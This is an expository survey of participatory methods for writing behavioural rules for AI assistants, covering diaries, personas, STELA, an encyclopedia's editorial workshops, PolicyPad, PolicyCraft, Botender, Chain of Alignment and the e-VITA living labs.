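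For role play, one member could type as a worried tenant while a caseworker answers in place of the assistant, and an organiser could note what the caseworker asks before giving advice. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a related tool called Roleplay-doh. In Roleplay-doh, a language model plays a part, experts write feedback on its performance, and the software turns it into principles.

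### Misalignment diaries

*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) combined a diary with a design workshop. The 12 participants were academics, in fields from machine learning to the humanities, who used language models as research assistants. For two weeks they noted moments when "the AI's response didn't quite fit the situation". Each entry recorded what they had asked for and why, what was wrong with the response, what they did about it and whether that worked.

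Many entries described plain errors, such as invented sources and authors. Others described answers that were too narrow or badly judged. One participant asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked for advice on handling distress among research participants, and the model suggested that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis was at odds with the study's approach. Some participants complained about the model's manner, as when ChatGPT called its code fixes bulletproof and they failed. A few reported no misalignment at all. Those who intervened mostly reworded their requests, in one case with "a bit of angry wording". Another participant had no interest in learning prompting tricks.

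The participants then met in four groups of three for about three hours, one group in person and the others online. Each person described two diary entries, and the group discussed what had happened, why it mattered and what values were at stake. The organisers defined "values" but gave no list of them, because a list might have influenced the answers. The groups named research values such as integrity and reliability, and broader ones such as sustainability and care. Each group picked one kind of misalignment and restated it as a goal by completing the sentence "We want an LLM that lets us...". Participants then chose pictures to express how they wanted to relate to the model. One person picked goat herding, because goats are less obedient than sheep and a few "rogue" answers can ruin the whole job.

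Finally, participants designed controls on a blank interface. Some wanted to adjust responses, with sliders for competing values or with filters for language and date. Others wanted to see where an answer came from, for example on a world map with a compass for shifting its geographic focus. Several thought people should sometimes not use the model at all, and one proposed a daily limit. One group also wanted users to share responsibility, for instance through a common library of efficient prompts.

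The work produced no rule for the assistant's behaviour. The four goals came closest, but most of them are too general to help choose between two responses. One group wanted to work with vulnerable people "carefully and responsibly", through nuanced and reflexive interactions. Another group came closer to a rule by asking for honesty when the model can't be as precise as the user wants.

This was partly by design. Arzberger and colleagues were studying how people might shape a model while using it, and their sentence template told participants to focus on the user and not on what the AI does. But they also report that participants often struggled to connect an incident to a value, and a value to a goal or a control. Detail disappeared along the way. The entry about distress could have supported a fairly usable rule:

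> If a researcher excludes people in acute crisis from a study, do not present this as a flaw in the design.

That participant's group settled on nuance and reflexivity as its values. A group that needs a specification would do better to draft rules directly from diary entries and use the discussion of values to check them. The entries can also serve as tests, because anyone can repeat the request to the assistant and see whether the fault recurs.

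Diaries work best for people who can recognise a bad answer. An academic will often spot an invented author in her own field, but a tenant who gets the wrong deadline for a court form may find out only after she has missed it. The association would therefore also need a caseworker to read some of the conversations, with members' consent.

### From quotations to sample dialogues

Guan and colleagues worked with 38 people in the Netherlands on assistants that support young people's everyday well-being. They recruited through community health organisations, mainly to reach young people from poorer backgrounds. In workshops, 24 young people created seven personas, which are fictional profiles with routines, relationships and worries. The other 14 participants, a mix of young people, parents and youth care workers, then read the personas in interviews of 30 to 45 minutes and said what an assistant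 should know about each one, what it should ask and what it should leave alone.

A persona lets people discuss a particular case without having to talk about themselves. It can also show how little an assistant can learn from a label. One care worker pointed out that obsessive-compulsive disorder differs from person to person and that "you don't know what it means for Ashley", one of the personas. In *Leveraging Participatory Personas for Reflexive Co-design of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Guan, Giri and colleagues (2026) report preliminary findings from the same project that participants wanted an assistant to look beyond demographic and clinical labels, to details such as relationships, routines and literacy. The method's weakness is that Ashley is not a real person, so nobody can ask her whether the interviewees understood her correctly.

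The researchers sorted the interview quotations into four strategies and wrote sample dialogue for each. One strategy, leaving decisions to the user, drew on a young person's comment, "I wouldn't go to an AI to make a choice about something." A sample line for it is "I can help you think through the options, but the choice is yours." Another young person had said that what matters is how the person finds something difficult, not the word "difficult" itself. For this, the researchers wrote the line "What makes it difficult for you specifically?"

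Is a sample dialogue a specification? It is certainly easy to implement, since a developer can train a model on it or a deployer can paste it into the standing instructions. It also settles what to say in cases very like the one it shows. But it doesn't identify which of its features matter. One of the samples has the assistant offer to listen, help sort things out, think through options or help with a next step. A model could learn from this to find out what kind of help someone wants, or to open every conversation with a menu of four choices. The line about the choice being yours would also be a poor reply to someone who had decided to stop eating, and nothing in it marks that limit. (The study deliberately left clinical problems aside.)

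Guan and colleagues reduce the difficulty by pairing each sample dialogue with a written strategy, for example that the assistant should avoid "directive or expert-like advice". The pair is a much better candidate for a specification than either part alone, because it includes both a statement of what matters and an example of it. But the pairs give no way to resolve conflicts between values. For example, one young person worried about others "becoming addicted to talking to such a tool", yet most of the strategies have the assistant keep asking questions. Guan and colleagues did not examine disagreements between young people, parents and care workers, or test whether a model could learn the strategies.

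### STELA

An earlier project at Google DeepMind did produce a list of rules. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) ran eight 90-minute online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023, two for each of four communities in the United States. The 44 participants were 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians.

Participants reacted to conversations in which a chatbot had probably done something wrong. Experts on online abuse first listed hateful or demeaning themes for each community. The researchers then had a language model play both a hostile user and a chatbot. For each session, they chose six to ten conversations that were neither obviously harmless nor grossly offensive, expecting these to show where people draw the line. Before the session, participants rated each response on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons. They then discussed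 it with a professional moderator and rated it again.

In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot replied that after five years in industry the user was "no longer considered underprivileged". Participants thought the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from applying. One wanted it to admit that it couldn't judge and to refer the user to somebody who could.

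Two of the researchers wrote the rules from participants' comments and merged similar ones across groups, which left 38. For example, a complaint that a response "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental. Outside experts then checked whether the rules were faithful to what participants had said. Bergman and colleagues compared these rules with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the share of each set's rules in each category, with some rules counted more than once.

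| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Humble, e.g. no unfounded assumptions | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Honest about itself | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Respectful of human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| Deferential, e.g. does not seek power | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

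The community rules put more weight than the developers' rules on fair, well-sourced and modest answers, and less on avoiding harm. Bergman and colleagues conjecture that people whose experience is often dismissed may especially want a chatbot not to do the same. The examples participants saw could also explain the difference. They were conversations about race, gender and migration, and as far as the published procedure shows, none involved a chatbot that sought power, so the absence of rules about power-seeking is weak evidence that participants didn't care about it. The developers' rules date from 2022 and 2023, so the comparison doesn't apply to their current documents.

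As specifications, the rules are much better than "be respectful". One rule, which came partly from complaints like those about the scholarship, forbids the chatbot to assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions that the user hasn't stated, and two readers could check a transcript against it. However, the rules are not ranked, and Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that some are in tension with others. They also left open whether community rules reduce harm more than developers' rules do.

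Later projects have mostly tried to give participants more of the work. In Feng and colleagues' study, clinicians and lawyers drafted rules themselves and tried them on a model. The Collective Intelligence Project, which had earlier helped Anthropic draft a constitution with public input, reports in *Community Models* that it has prototyped a repeatable process any group could use to shape an openly released model. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries with their own public models revise a constitution in repeated rounds of participation, and uses Denmark as its example.

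### Threats to validity

A rule from a workshop might reflect how the workshop was run more than what the participants value. The best measurements of facilitator influence come from experiments with AI facilitators. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people, in groups of three with five minutes to talk, divided a real donation budget between charities. AI facilitators did not significantly improve agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and they reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator shifted the allocations.

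The analysis of these shifts was exploratory, and the study had no human facilitators for comparison. Still, the shifts are a good reason not to treat participants' satisfaction as proof of a neutral process. Human organisers can influence participants before discussion starts. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) reports that opening remarks about the benefits of collaboration may have primed people to rate the workshop highly.

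Scripts are an obvious way to limit a facilitator's bias, but they can make the facilitator clumsy. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), participants found an AI facilitator with a fixed expert script rushed and pushy. A version that had learned when to step in seemed more patient and neutral to them, though only 3.1% more participants had no complaints. Feng and colleagues used the same facilitator for every session, which makes the groups comparable but exposes them all to the same bias. The outside check in STELA applies later, when researchers interpret what people said, and it depends on keeping the original quotations.

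The choice of examples is easier to correct, because participants can supply their own. The first STELA session for each community ended with a question about what was missing, and the researchers used the answers to choose conversations for the second. Feng and colleagues let experts extend the scenarios they received or write new ones. They compared their system with a simpler editor that had the same live model but no built-in scenarios. Of the rules that experts wrote with the full system, 51.9% contained something not found in existing published rules, compared with 18.2% for the simpler editor. Part of that difference may arise because the full system also suggested rules after experts had edited a response, and the groups accepted every suggestion. Other experts rated the two sets of rules about equal in quality, despite the difference in new material.

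Dominant speakers are harder to deal with, partly because a session sometimes depends on them. In the workshops behind *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), professional caregivers with better English explained the tasks to others and became informal "co-facilitators", which worried the organisers. Patients may also hold back in front of the relatives who look after them. Having a facilitator invite quieter people to speak may not be enough. Parisi and colleagues found that participants felt more included with an AI facilitator, but the transcripts showed no more equal participation. Private ratings before and after discussion, as in STELA, at least record views that participants did not voice. They would also help with excessive politeness, as in Feng and colleagues' groups, where experts rarely challenged one another directly.

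Participants may also misjudge what a model can do or what a feature's downsides would be for them. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) describes two days of co-design with 13 people aged 18 to 24, who talked to chatbots and made storyboards and paper prototypes. They wanted a chatbot to begin by asking about things like ethnicity and household dynamics so that its advice would fit their lives. But they rarely discussed the privacy implications, and they had difficulty picturing what safeguards would look like.

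The usual remedy is a briefing. For *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), researchers explained the limits of language models to social service staff before asking them to sketch tools. But some of what they explained in 2023, such as how little text a model could take in at once, soon went out of date. A briefing can also steer people, because someone has to decide which successes and failures to mention, as *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) acknowledges. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a more active version where people play a model in training. The 141 people who did so averaged 55.2 on a self-reported measure of AI literacy, against 51.4 for a control group of 133. This moderate gain is not evidence that they would write better rules.

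Trying a rule on a live model requires less explanation. Feng and colleagues observed 19 workshops in which OpenAI asked nine clinicians to help draft rules for conversations about mental health. The clinicians couldn't see the effects of their rules because they had no model that followed them. One warned that a sensible-looking rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". Later groups had such a model. They noticed faults and could rewrite a rule and get a new response in the same session. The association could do this in its two hours by typing each draft rule into the assistant's instructions and asking about the mould again. It should use the model it intends to launch with.

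## Turning discussion into written rules

By the end of a good workshop, the tenants' association would have marked-up responses, strong opinions about the letter on mould and perhaps one draft rule. Somebody then has to turn the responses and opinions into text that a model can follow. Researchers often do this alone, as two did for STELA. Editors and researchers at a Nordic encyclopedia did it together in 2026, in what is probably the clearest example of a workshop that produced a specification.

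### The encyclopedia's two workshops

Editors can check every encyclopedia article before publication, but they cannot check every answer an assistant writes on demand. In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) describe how they helped the editors of an unnamed online encyclopedia write down the standard they would otherwise apply by hand. The project had already decided that the assistant would answer only from the encyclopedia's articles, turn away questions outside their scope and prefer the most relevant material, so the editors' standard covers how the assistant writes its answers.

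The researchers began in late 2025 with a Future Workshop, a format in which people criticise the present situation, imagine a better one and plan how to reach it. Four senior editors took part, all of whom helped train new editors. They worried most about reliability, because some articles were outdated or contradicted each other and the assistant might repeat them. They also found the prototype's tone too formal for the site's users, many of whom are young or have no academic background. The workshop ended with plans to filter sources by quality and date and to redesign the tone for younger readers. But the editors could not say how the tone should change in terms a developer could use, and Enni and colleagues concluded that the plans "lacked concreteness".

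A session in spring 2026 used a different format, again with four senior editors, three of whom had attended in 2025. Beforehand, the editors received 20 questions that real users had asked a public prototype, along with its answers. Each editor chose three answers and edited them as they would any other text. In the session they presented their changes, and the group turned the reasons for them into a running list of values, good practices and limits. The list could contain contradictions at first, which the group then tried to resolve. Where the editors could not agree, they were supposed to specify which entry took priority and when.

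Next, the editors saw four answers that the researchers had designed to provoke them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written them as a plain-language assistant, a popular-science storyteller, a friend of middle-school pupils and a social media personality with a taste for emojis. The editors corrected these answers together, with the added condition that every change had to be based on an entry in the list. If a change seemed necessary and no entry supported it, they had to amend the list. Finally, they ranked the entries by value and implementation effort.

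The result was a standard with five values and twelve rules. Enni and colleagues do not say which rule serves which value, but most pairings are easy to infer.

| Value | Rules that appear to serve it |
|---|---|
| Respect the reader's time and attention | Start with a paragraph that sums up the answer; keep fine detail for the text below it |
| Provide appropriate context | Say where and when historical events took place; show how the assistant understood the question |
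| Present content pedagogically | Define essential concepts; cut jargon and academic phrasing; illustrate key concepts with examples, but only from the source articles |
| Do not talk down to the reader | Do not address the reader directly; assume nothing about the reader |
| Maintain a neutral and measured tone | No value judgements or emotion; no figurative or narrative language |
| None in particular | Follow the house style on formal matters such as abbreviations |

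### From a value to a rule

The rules about the reader's time came from answers like the one the prototype gave when a user asked when trains left on a certain city route. It described the geography and history of the stations, and only then pointed out that an encyclopedia was a poor place to ask. The editors wanted the conclusion first, even when it was a refusal, with more depth below for people who needed it. Their own articles already followed this pattern.

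The rules against talking down to readers came largely from the editors' reactions to the provocative answers. The editors thought these answers gave the right information in the right amount, but they disliked the tone, especially the "I" and "you" of ordinary chatbots. One editor felt that a writer who tries to "crawl into the reader's head" is "on rather shaky ground". The group arrived at one rule that the assistant should not address readers directly and another that it should not make assumptions about them.

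"Do not talk down to the reader" is hardly a better instruction to a model than the tenants' "be respectful", because people disagree about what is condescending. The rule against direct address is much more exact, and anyone can check most of it by searching the answers for the word "you". Some of the other rules still depend on judgement, since two editors could disagree about which concepts in an answer are essential.

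The 2026 workshop produced rules when the 2025 one had not, which Enni and colleagues attribute to tacit knowledge like that of Ehn's typographers. Editing an answer draws on an editor's ability to recognise a bad one, and having to justify the edit turns that judgement into text. In 2025 the editors had wanted a tone for younger readers, but in 2026 they objected to chatty answers and ended up with a standard close to the one for ordinary articles.

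Enni and colleagues read this as a sign that the method reaches genuine institutional values instead of generalities that sound good. That may be right, but the researchers had asked senior editors to edit text according to their professional practice, so it is not surprising that the result resembled it. Some of the provocative answers were also close to caricature, and the workshop tested few intermediate tones. An editor who rejected emojis might have accepted an occasional "you" in an otherwise sober answer.

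The comparison between the two workshops is also informal. Only the second set out to write a standard, and it could build on what the researchers had learned in 2025. The result is still useful to the tenants' association, because what the editors had to do differed greatly between the workshops and the materials were easy to gather. The association could collect 20 real questions in a week.

### What became of the standard

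The most immediate result was a new format. The prototype had answered conversationally, but the new version uses an impersonal third person, opens with a summary, can add a note on how it interpreted the question, and puts the detail underneath. The team did this mainly by giving the model instructions and other material with each question, and by using constrained generation, in which software forces its output into a set structure. They started with these changes because the editors had ranked them highly and they suited the available techniques.

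Enni and colleagues do not report how often the answers follow the twelve rules. They propose regular future meetings where editors would review answers for compliance and look for new problems. The case therefore shows that a workshop can produce an implementable text, but whether the assistant follows it is unknown.

Management also cared about reliability, but put at least as much weight on accessibility, particularly for younger and less educated readers, and was more willing to depart from the formal style. The editors were prepared to lose some readers, and one said it was "okay for us to require our reader put in some work". Enni and colleagues suggest treating the editors' rules as outer limits, within which designers and others can still decide how to address different audiences. This division is sensible for the ban on emotional judgements but works less well for the ban on direct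 address, because that ban settles the disputed question in the editors' favour.

The readers did not take part, which matters most for rules based on a guess about readers' feelings. Nobody asked a 16-year-old, for example, whether "you" sounds condescending. The young people who worked with Guan and colleagues inspired sample lines such as "What makes it difficult for you specifically?" That line would break the encyclopedia's rules twice, though each group could be right about its own assistant.

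Management also owns the project and can override the standard without asking the editors. As Enni and colleagues acknowledge, the editors had influence but no power over the outcome. In Arnstein's terms that is still tokenism, however good the discussion was. The researchers recommend making the editors formal co-owners and treating the standard like a constitution, which management could change only through an editorial procedure. There is a precedent for this, since the encyclopedia already has such a standard for its articles.

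### Testing a rule while writing it

The encyclopedia's editors settled their rules before they could see an answer written under them. In policy prototyping, a group instead drafts a rule, sees at once how a model responds under it, and revises the rule before anybody trains a model on it. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024) introduced the practice and argues that language models suit it unusually well, because a change to their instructions takes effect immediately. Legislators cannot test a tax that quickly. Feng (2025), in a workshop talk of the same name, criticised many earlier ways of collecting public input for being linear, meaning that people contribute but cannot then confirm that the result matches what they meant.

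Feng and colleagues built the software PolicyPad for this purpose. Everyone in the group types in one shared document, and each person also has a private panel with a model that takes the current draft as its standing instructions. The panel contains sample conversations, and an expert can request a new response to any of them or continue the conversation as the user. When the group saves a draft, the software produces new responses for all the conversations, so whoever wrote a rule for one case can see how it affects the others. The group can also open a response for everyone, rewrite it together and receive a suggested rule that would lead the model to write something similar.

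The evaluation involved 22 experts, 10 in mental health and 12 in law, in eight groups of two to four. Each group spent 25 minutes writing rules about an assistant's tone and another 25 on guardrails, meaning hard limits for safety and legal compliance. They used PolicyPad for one task and the simpler editor for the other. Their rules included the following, in paraphrase:

- Law: answer people who ask what they can do, but send those who ask what they should do to a lawyer.
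- Law: find out which jurisdiction the user is in before giving a full response.
- Mental health: repeat or paraphrase what users say, as therapists do in a technique called motivational interviewing, but not when there is an immediate risk of harm.
- Mental health: if a user is in great distress, give the crisis numbers with little other text.

Several of these rules would do well on the six requirements. The rule about paraphrasing includes its own exception and so settles a conflict between two good practices, as the tenants' exception for court papers does. The rule that separates "can" from "should" is elegant but easier to get around. A tenant who asks whether she can stop paying rent gets an answer, while one who asks whether she should gets a referral, although both probably want to know the same thing. The member with mould in her children's bedroom asked for a letter, which the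 rule does not cover.

The experts noticed the model became less judgemental and better at asking for missing information as they revised their drafts. One lawyer found that the responses reflected everything the group had discussed, and was pleased that the model "still manages to give a fair amount of information". These were impressions from a handful of conversations, and nobody counted how often the model followed each rule.

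The experiment also cannot show that seeing the consequences leads to better rules, because the experts had a live model for both tasks. Even the finding that PolicyPad's rules contained more new material is uncertain, because novelty is hard to measure. GPT-4.1 first discarded every rule that it did not classify as new under three definitions, and two researchers judged the rest. Before they discussed their disagreements, the researchers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

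The case for testing rules on a live model rests mainly on the 19 earlier workshops, where clinicians had no live model, and on the common-sense expectation that a group that sees a rule produce a bad response will usually fix the rule. But testing does not settle disagreements about which responses are bad. Mental health experts disagreed about whether a model should ever act like a therapist, and some accepted it as a stopgap for people on long waiting lists. Some lawyers thought it irresponsible for a model to suggest legal steps, while others did not mind, since a model is not bound by lawyers' professional duties. PolicyPad has no procedure for deciding such questions. Feng and colleagues expect that further rounds, using conversations written to probe a disagreement, would resolve some of them.

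The PolicyPad paper also describes its results as rough prototypes. Someone would still have to polish the wording, add examples and have lawyers approve the text before a company could train a model on it, and the study did not take these steps. A deployer like the tenants' association would have less left to do, because PolicyPad's rules already work as standing instructions.

### Voting on cases

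Small groups of professionals can often reach agreement through discussion, but larger and more mixed groups need a way to find out what they disagree about. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) let students write the rules on using AI in their own courses. These rules govern people, but the same method can be used to write rules for a model.

The method depends on separating what a draft rule would allow from what people think should be allowed. Suppose a draft lets students use AI freely for programming assignments as long as they credit it. Someone could add the case of a student who has AI write the whole assignment and credits it properly. That person records whether the draft would allow the case, and everyone then votes on whether the course should allow it, regardless of the draft. If the draft would allow the case but most people would forbid it, a yellow warning appears,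 and somebody can rewrite the draft. If people are split on the case itself, they need to discuss it, because new wording will not help.

The tenants would have saved some time by making this distinction. Two members who argue about whether the assistant should "respect people's decisions" may only dislike each other's phrasing and want the same response to the member with mould. They may also agree on the phrase but want opposite responses. A vote on the response would show whether they disagree about what the assistant should do.

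For three days, students in two university courses used either PolicyCraft or a version without cases. In one course, 14 of the 19 rules written with PolicyCraft won clear majority support, compared with 7 of the 31 written with the version without cases. In the second course, the figures were 8 of 11 and 7 of 19. Votes on individual rules were also less evenly split in the PolicyCraft groups, and students in those groups found it easier to understand why others disagreed with them.

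These figures are encouraging, but the percentages slightly overstate PolicyCraft's advantage. In the second course, the two groups produced almost the same number of well-supported rules, and the main difference was that the group without cases also wrote a dozen unsuccessful ones. PolicyCraft also had AI assistants that suggested cases and wording, and the other version did not, so the cases may not explain all of the improvement. Students from outside the courses, who did not know how the rules were written, rated the two sets about equally. Several found the PolicyCraft rules clearer about what was allowed, while one thought them "a little too comprehensive".

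*Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to bots, the automated accounts that greet newcomers or answer questions in online communities. The system is designed for Discord, a chat platform where each community has its own server. A community writes a task as a trigger, which describes when the bot should respond, and an action, which describes how. One group of friends wanted the bot to respond to angry language by talking like an old cowboy calming his horse.

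Before anyone can save a change, the software generates test messages and shows the bot's replies. It checks for ambiguous phrases, wording that fits only one situation, and side effects on the community, such as discouraging newcomers. The author of the change must vote on at least one reply, and so must anyone who wants to vote for putting the task into use. By default, a task needs three votes in favour. The software keeps every reply that somebody has voted on and runs the same messages again after each later change, so that fixing one problem does not bring back another unnoticed.

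In a separate test, 90 people compared Botender's test messages with ordinary ones, and most thought Botender's revealed more that needed fixing. The system then ran for five days on six Discord servers, where 31 members made 137 proposals and put 69 tasks into use, though the study had required only 18. Members said they were responding to a specific case in 59% of edits. Seeing the bot's replies also changed decisions. One group had doubts about a task that mentioned religion but adopted it after seeing appropriate replies. Another group hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing how its replies dismissed people's feelings.

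A joke that falls flat on Discord does little damage. The bots also answered each message without memory of the conversation, whereas the tenants' assistant would need test conversations of several turns, because its most important rule depends on whether it has asked about court papers. Botender did not check for conflicts between tasks, although some participants wanted it to. The vote was also less democratic than it looks, because on the largest server six people took part on behalf of 429 members, and three of them could put a task into use for everyone. Kuo and colleagues accept that software alone will not change who holds power in a community.

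### Public aims and expert rules

PolicyPad relies on experts, and Botender on whichever members have access. In the *Chain of Alignment* experiment, researchers asked the public which outcomes an assistant should bring about or avoid, and left experts to work out which behaviour would achieve this. They divided the work this way to keep people's values separate from their predictions.

They tested the idea in 2024 on requests about mental health, which they divided into general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. The procedure had four steps:

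1. Around 300 Americans discussed the subject online and submitted more than 1,000 statements. GPT-4 condensed those with broad support across demographic groups into draft aims.
2. Seven mental health experts improved the draft.
3. Another 300 or so people voted on it. An aim survived if more than 75% supported it overall and more than 66% did so in the least favourable demographic group.
4. The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of request, partly from GPT-4's suggestions, and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each aim.

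Public support for the final sets of aims was between 96% and 98%, and at least 92% in every demographic group. A similar earlier process, in which the public voted on a policy for how models should behave, reached 76% support. The researchers suspect that separating aims from predictions explains the increase, since people who disagree about what a rule will do can still want the same outcome.

A less flattering explanation for the near-unanimous support is that the aims were hard to oppose. The researchers partly accept this when they write that agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies. One aim, for example, is that a user in a high-risk situation should take appropriate action, and it is hard to imagine anyone voting against that. The participants were also unusually positive about AI, with 29% more excited than concerned, compared with 10% in a national survey. Support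 for the aims is real but easily won, and it does not extend to the rules, because the public never voted on them.

Experts can probably write some rules without the public's involvement. The public wanted users not to come away with a clinically inaccurate picture of mental health, so the experts wrote that the assistant should never promise that a recommendation will improve someone's symptoms. This is a professional judgement about how people misunderstand advice. The public also wanted users to feel validated and reassured, and for this the experts wrote that the assistant should highlight the user's strengths, with a line calling it "commendable" to seek help. Someone could support the aim but find that line patronising, so the choice of tone is also a question of values, which the experts decided on the public's behalf.

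The researchers then turned the rules into a score for any response. For each rule and aim, they took the share of experts who thought the rule would help and subtracted the share who thought it would hurt. The average over all aims is the rule's weight. These weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, so experts expected every rule to do more good than harm. A language model then graded each response on each applicable rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it:

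score = sum of (weight × grade) ÷ sum of weights

If two rules have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, a response that fully follows the more important one and breaks the other scores (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 0.5.

To test the score, mental health experts judged directly how well 65 responses served the aims. Their judgements correlated with the scores at 0.84. In pairs of one response the experts judged to serve the aims and one they judged to work against them, the first scored higher about 96% of the time. Giving every rule the same weight lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.83.

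This is a good result for an early experiment, and it suggests that a short list of written rules can capture much of what experts see in a response. But the experiment covered only 65 responses, and the researchers did not compare the rules with the simpler method they mention of having a model grade responses directly against the aims. If that worked equally well, the main reason to write rules would be that people can read and dispute them. The experiment also used the rules only to score responses, not to steer an assistant.

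An incidental finding was that the experts' personal support for a rule was a poor guide to how much it contributed to an accurate score. Their judgements of whether a rule would serve the aims were somewhat better. The evidence is weak because there were so few rules, but it takes workshop organisers no extra effort to ask caseworkers what a rule will achieve instead of whether they like it.

### Wording, conflicts and sign-off

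The approaches differ most in what happens at the end, when somebody has to finalise the text.

| Approach | Who writes the final wording | How the group settles conflicts | What participants see before signing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia workshop | Editors and researchers together | Discussion, with an order of priority where they still disagree | Old and provocative answers, but none written under the new rules |
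| PolicyPad | Experts, sometimes with a model's suggested wording | Discussion only, so some conflicts stay open | Live responses under the current draft |
| Botender | Any member with access | Votes on replies, then at least three votes for the task | The bot's replies to test messages |
| *Chain of Alignment* | Experts, partly from a model's suggestions | A public vote on aims and expert ratings of rules | The public sees the aims, but not the rules or their effects |

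The encyclopedia's editors and PolicyPad's experts had the most control over the wording of the rules, and the public in *Chain of Alignment* had the least. But people who have this control may not use it. One PolicyPad participant accepted the software's suggested rules even when these "weren't necessarily dead on". If nobody corrects an approximate rule, the model that suggested it has in effect written part of the specification.

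None of the approaches fully resolves conflicts between values. A vote produces a decision without the reasons that people may need to decide the next difficult case. Discussion does provide reasons, but it favours whoever is most confident or least polite. The encyclopedia's rule for deadlocks, to write down which entry takes priority in which circumstances, is the most useful device here because it puts the outcome in the specification itself. However, the published standard contains no such priorities, so it is unclear how much the editors needed them.

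Letting participants see the effects of the rules before approving them seems the easiest of the three to add. The encyclopedia could have added its twelve rules to the prototype's instructions and shown the editors the results the same day. The public in *Chain of Alignment* could have voted on pairs of responses written with and without the experts' rules, which would also have shown whether they found "commendable" patronising.

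In the tenants' case, this check would add a step to the division of labour that Steingrüber and Baum suggest. Members and experts would still handle different parts of the drafting, but members would see how the assistant responds under the finished rules before voting on them.

### What gets lost on the way to a rule

Even a careful process loses some of what people said, and part of that loss is deliberate. *Beyond Preferences* argues that someone has to rewrite the reasons people give, because many refer only to one particular prompt, mix several ideas or use informal language. A comment such as "that's a bit much" is clear to the people in the room but not to a model. Whoever rewrites it has to check that the new version would still lead to the response the speaker wanted.

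The encyclopedia's written rules may not capture everything its editors discussed. One editor had picked an answer about a form of neurodivergence. Everything in it was true, but it left out information that would have kept it from confirming readers' prejudices. The editors agreed that this would be "very problematic", and one said that such an answer had to be longer and more complex. Their standard includes the value of appropriate context, but the rules that seem to serve it concern dates, places and how the assistant understood the question. None of the twelve rules requires the assistant to add information when a short answer could feed a prejudice, and the rule on reducing complexity may even discourage it. A developer working only from the rules would not know that the editors had discussed this problem.

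The students in the PolicyCraft study wrote rules around cases, so their text kept many distinctions. One rule on programming assignments allowed AI to produce broad outlines of a program but not step-by-step ones. The instructors valued this detail but found that some rules overlapped and needed merging, so they drafted the final versions themselves and then showed them to the students. Merging can easily erase distinctions, and here the instructors, who had authority over the course, decided which ones to keep.

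Which rules get adopted also depends on what the developer can build. The encyclopedia's team began with changes that suited their tools, and a summary at the top is far easier to enforce than a sense of when a subject needs care. This is a reasonable first step, but it becomes a problem if nobody returns to the harder rules.

The easiest safeguard is to keep the cases behind each rule. A rule summarises judgements about particular responses, and the group can store those judgements next to it, as Botender does with its saved replies. If a later editor shortens the rule, the group can rerun the cases to check whether the assistant still responds as people wanted. The encyclopedia's editors would keep the answer on neurodivergence together with the corrected version. The tenants would keep the letter about mould and add a message about court papers for a parking fine, so that the next person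 to edit the wording can see what the exception was for.

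## Living labs and field trials of assistants

Living labs test a technology with its users where they live or work. They last longer than an afternoon session in which a group types a draft rule into an assistant and sees how it handles a few messages, so they can show whether people still use the assistant after two months and what they have come to dislike about it.

### The living-lab cycle in e-VITA

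In a living lab, the organisers recruit partners and users and find out what the users need. They build a prototype, place it in homes or workplaces, observe how people use it, and revise it before repeating the steps.

The e-VITA project followed this pattern fairly closely. The European Union and the Japanese government funded it for three years to develop a "virtual coach" that talks to older people about subjects such as exercise, nutrition, mood and social life. *Interaction with a Virtual Coach for Active and Healthy Ageing* (McTear, Jokinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the work up to the first test in people's homes. The EU-Japan Centre, which promotes cooperation between the two economies, also summarises that test. CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, and *Empowering Smart Aging*, a technical paper on the system, describe the main trial.

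| Stage | Participants | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 58, in Germany, France, Italy and Japan | Described by telephone what a coach should look like, do and talk about |
| Living labs | 13 in Germany, 4 in Japan | Tried out devices, including a chatbot about nutrition and a small robot called Nao |
| First home test | 20 (McTear and colleagues) or 36 (EU-Japan Centre) | Lived with coaching devices and sensors, for two to seven weeks |
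| Main trial | 140 (CORDIS) or 240 (*Empowering Smart Aging*) | Used the revised system for about six months, or belonged to a control group |

The participant numbers do not match. For the home test, the lower figure may leave out people who quit, whom McTear and colleagues excluded, or people who joined after the paper was written. The gap of 100 in the main trial is harder to explain. If half of the 240 people were in the control group, 120 would have had the coach, which does not match CORDIS's figure either.

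The prototype ran on Rasa, open-source software in which developers write sample conversations called stories. In one story, a user asks which preventive medical examinations to have. The coach asks whether the user is male or female, because the answer depends on it, and then looks up the list. Much of the coach's behaviour was therefore already explicit, and participants could in principle have edited it line by line.

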